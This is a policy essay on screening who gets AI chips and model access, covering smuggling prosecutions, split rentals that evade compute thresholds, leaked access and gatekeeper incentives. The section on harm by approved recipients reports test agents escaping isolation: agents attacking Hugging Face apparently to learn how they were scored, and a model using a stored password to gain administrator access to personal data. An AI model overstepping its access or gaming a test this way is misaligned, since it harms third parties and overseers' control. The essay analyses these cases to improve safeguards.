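A customer can prove its identity and still lie about who will use the goods. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false shipping papers to hide the destination. More than $50 million of their funding came from China, so a check on the source of the money might have raised suspicion.

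Prosecutors have alleged similar schemes at very different scales. A Florida indictment of November 2025 alleged that four people had sent about 400 older A100 chips to China by way of other Asian countries, partly through a property company that did no property business. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They alleged that the group had diverted servers through a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of them, and had misled inspectors about where the servers were. The claims about Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, are also allegations. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that the company made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

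Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If each chip cost roughly $30,000, the whole Texas case involved about 5,300 chips, or 4 per cent of that median. Researchers can therefore learn more from prosecutions about smugglers' methods than about how many chips they move.

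The best repair is to check where the chips are after delivery. Suppose that a buyer of 1,000 chips has diverted 200 of them (an invented figure). An inspector who picked 14 at random and asked to see each one would discover a missing chip with probability

1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 96 per cent.

If the buyer had diverted only 20, the inspector would need to check about 140 chips to be equally confident. The inspector has to choose which chips to check and confirm the identity of each one, because counting boxes would not reveal a substitution. These inspections are a form of monitoring, but screening helps if the gatekeeper makes the buyer agree to them before the sale.

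End users can be even harder to identify when they reach a model through someone else's access. According to Anthropic's September report, the Chinese developer Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as those of its own Kimi model. Anthropic believes that one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of one person. That customer had never applied for access to Claude and did not know that Claude was answering, so no question on an application form could have identified them. Anthropic had to find the relay from its traffic, and could fix the failure only through monitoring and account closures.

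### Demand split between providers

The logistics company could rent chips from several cloud providers. Each might check the company properly and find nothing wrong with its small order. The clearest example of this danger is hypothetical. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, its developers could have hidden the training by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each.

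Splitting one training run across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips need to exchange results constantly. Ansari reports that start-ups have now trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised their work only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them. Software that recognises AI training from usage data is less accurate when a run is split.

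The November 2026 chip rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, but not across unconnected ones. Suppose that a restricted company rents 700 H200-class chips at each of ten unconnected sites that have no other restricted customers. Each site provides 11.2 million TPP, just under the threshold of 12 million. If the 7,000 chips were busy 40 per cent of the time, they would together perform 10^25 operations in

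10^25 ÷ (7,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.6 million seconds,

or about 41 days, compared with 386 days for a tenant that stayed at 750 chips on one site. Even if slow connections wasted a third of the work, it would take only about 62 days.

The best fix would be a shared register of large rentals, organised by beneficial owner. It could work without every provider taking part, because reports from any two of the ten sites would add up to 1,400 chips, well over the threshold. But both reports have to lead to the same owner. If the customer used ten companies with ten nominee owners, the register would list ten small tenants, and the gatekeepers would again face the problem of false identity. Providers would still be screening customers, but together, and they would also need a rule that set a limit for each customer instead of each data centre.

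### Access that leaks from approved organisations

A few members of a private online forum reportedly started using Mythos Preview on the day in April 2026 when Anthropic announced its limited release. They still had access when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had apparently not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

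Anthropic did not confirm the breach. In Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a spokesperson says only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. If Bloomberg's account is right, the group came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers rather than a badly chosen Project Glasswing partner, and Anthropic's checks on partners did not cover that supplier.

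Anthropic has confirmed another kind of leak, though not of a restricted model. Its September report describes extortionists who stole a company's API key, a secret code that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The organisations they compromised included a French retail chain. A system that checks only the key would not have distinguished their requests from the legitimate customer's.

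The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access, even if every organisation is trustworthy. Suppose that 200 approved organisations each give access to 50 people, and that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

If each organisation limited access to five people, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Background checks on individual staff would help a little, but the main fixes are ordinary security measures, such as hardware keys, codes that expire within hours and alerts when a model receives requests from an unfamiliar place. The gatekeeper should apply these measures to its own contractors before demanding them from customers.

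### Harm by approved recipients

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved organisations that would have passed any check on recipients. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cyber abilities in what was supposed to be isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them.

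Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July, when it said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a later filing in which Anthropic said four models had reached real systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during work with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model kept trying to complete an impossible task, found a stored password and gained administrator access to someone else's system, where it reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate.

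A gatekeeper that checked OpenAI or Anthropic's partner beforehand would have correctly found a genuine company with known owners, enough money, relevant experience and a lawful reason to test the models. Identity checks are meant to catch impostors and intent checks are meant to catch people who want to cause harm, but no one has shown that either was involved here. The harm came from what the models did in a faulty test environment. The applicant's honest answers could not have revealed the fault because the applicant did not know about it. OpenAI also did not have to apply to anyone for access when it tested its own agents.

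Say, with invented figures, that each of 200 recipients has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious accident during the year. The expected number of harmful recipients is then about

200 × 0.001 + 200 × 0.01 = 2.2.

A perfect check on intent would remove 0.2 of these and leave the other 2. As checks on malicious applicants improve, accidents make up a larger share of the remaining harm.

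The best fix is containment. Someone outside the testing team should confirm that the environment is isolated before each test, and the system should stop automatically if a supposedly isolated model contacts the outside world. A ten-hour session leaves plenty of time for an automatic stop to work. After its incidents, Anthropic suspended some of its cyber tests and paused higher-risk training, which are also safeguards other than screening. A gatekeeper could still help by inspecting the actual test set-up before approval. Both developers would probably have passed a general check of competence, since they employ some of the best security engineers in the field.

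### Substitutes outside the gate

An applicant whom every gatekeeper refuses can still download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. In late 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by about three months on average, while the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months. Both estimates concern general ability, so the lag for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, could be longer or shorter. Extra computing time can also narrow the gap. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

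Many harmful uses do not need a leading model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the computing power needed to repeat past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes with open models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten of Nvidia's V100 chips, which date from 2017, would exceed the upper estimate for every case. The ten would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Each V100 has a TPP of about 2,000, so ten have a total of about 20,000, or one six-hundredth of the threshold in the November rule.

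Lowering the threshold would not solve this. Puri also measured ordinary work, including protein research, spam detection and the transcription of customer calls, and found that each task needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A threshold low enough to block those campaigns would therefore block this work too. Puri simulated the computing involved but did not run the campaigns, and acknowledges that models of this size may not yet be good enough for all of them. The study also concentrates on digital fraud and manipulation. It gives good reason to doubt that compute screening can stop common scams, but is not a strong reason to abandon screening for attacks that need the strongest models.

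For those attacks, refusal buys time until an open equivalent arrives. How much the time is worth depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose that the harm attackers can do each month is proportional to the number of software flaws still unfixed, and that defenders fix a share f of the remaining flaws every month. If attackers have to wait L months, the share of flaws left when they start is (1 − f)^L, so the delay prevents

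1 − (1 − f)^L

of the total harm.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Harm prevented by a 4-month delay | By a 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 30% |
| 15% | 48% | 68% |
| 30% | 76% | 92% |

If defenders fix nothing during the delay, it only postpones the attacks, although a few months without attacks still help. Biology is closer to this case, because a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks can easily take longer than seven months.

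A gatekeeper can also waste the time gained by delaying attackers if it refuses access to defenders. If clumsy checks cut the monthly rate of repair from 15 to 5 per cent, a four-month delay prevents 19 per cent of the harm instead of 48. Copying also shortens the delay. If fraudulent accounts helped a rival release an open equivalent after four months instead of seven, the harm prevented at the 15 per cent repair rate would fall from 68 to 48 per cent.

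These figures affect the earlier rule for approving applicants, which counted only the harm that a refusal would prevent. At the 15 per cent rate, a four-month delay reduces an H of $1 billion to about $480 million, just below the $490 million threshold for approving everyone who passed the check. But a refused hospital can also use the open model after four months. If its $10,000 benefit builds up evenly over a year, the refusal costs it only about $3,300, and approval is worthwhile only if H is below about $160 million. At $480 million, the gatekeeper should still refuse.

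When people who would fail screening can use a substitute, such as an open-weight model, the main remedies lie outside screening. Developers can give defenders early access to new models, software companies can fix flaws faster, and banks can make fraud harder whichever model the fraudster uses. Developers of open-weight models can test them before release. Screening still has a smaller role, because the largest open models need a lot of hardware. Cloud providers can check customers who rent enough chips to run many copies, but they can't check someone who has ten old chips at home.

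### Gatekeepers with poor incentives

A gatekeeper may also know how to check an applicant and have good reasons not to. Take the logistics company's $6.48 million rental, and assume that the cloud provider would make a 30 per cent profit on it, or about $1.9 million. If an authority discovers only 2 per cent of negligent approvals, the fine would have to exceed

$1.94 million ÷ 0.02 = $97 million

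before ignoring the warning signs stopped being profitable, leaving aside any damage to the provider's reputation. Paying a private auditor doesn't remove the problem if the applicant chooses the auditor and can choose another next year. It would be better for applicants to pay into a common fund that assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their work, an arrangement that made pollution auditors more truthful in the Indian state of Gujarat. This would improve the screening itself.

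Governments can also acquire a financial interest in approving sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would take 25 per cent of the proceeds from H200 sales to approved customers in China. At that rate, the $2.4 billion of Chinese sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October 2026 would bring in about $600 million. The sum is small beside the federal budget, but a government that issues licences should not earn more by approving more of them. A fixed application fee, charged whether or not the licence is granted, would pay for the reviews without creating that incentive.

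Honest officials may still be too few to enforce the rules. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security pointed out that the Bureau of Industry and Security had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The bureau may have more now, but its November rule also added work by requiring licences for four countries in that region. If one officer could visit 50 of 1,000 sites a year, a smuggler operating for six months would face a 2.5 per cent chance of inspection. More inspectors and automatic location checks would help, though both enforce the rules after approval rather than screen recipients. Location checks could cover every suitable chip, leaving inspectors free to investigate those that failed to reply.

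Political favour is harder to prove. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's investor prospectus lists several government actions against the company. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk to national security. The nationality directive followed in June. The list is Anthropic's own account of risks to its revenue, and the sequence does not show that the February dispute influenced the June directive. But the government gave so few reasons that outsiders cannot rule it out. The same doubt applies to favourable decisions, such as the H200 approvals that officials reportedly rushed through.

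Besides publishing their criteria, officials should record a reason for each decision before they announce it. An inspector general, who investigates a government department from within, could test for favouritism by removing the companies' names from a sample of old files and having other reviewers decide the cases again. If companies on good terms with the government won approval noticeably less often without their names, that would be strong evidence that the names had influenced the original decisions. Reviewers would still recognise a few of the largest companies, so the test would work best on less well-known applicants.
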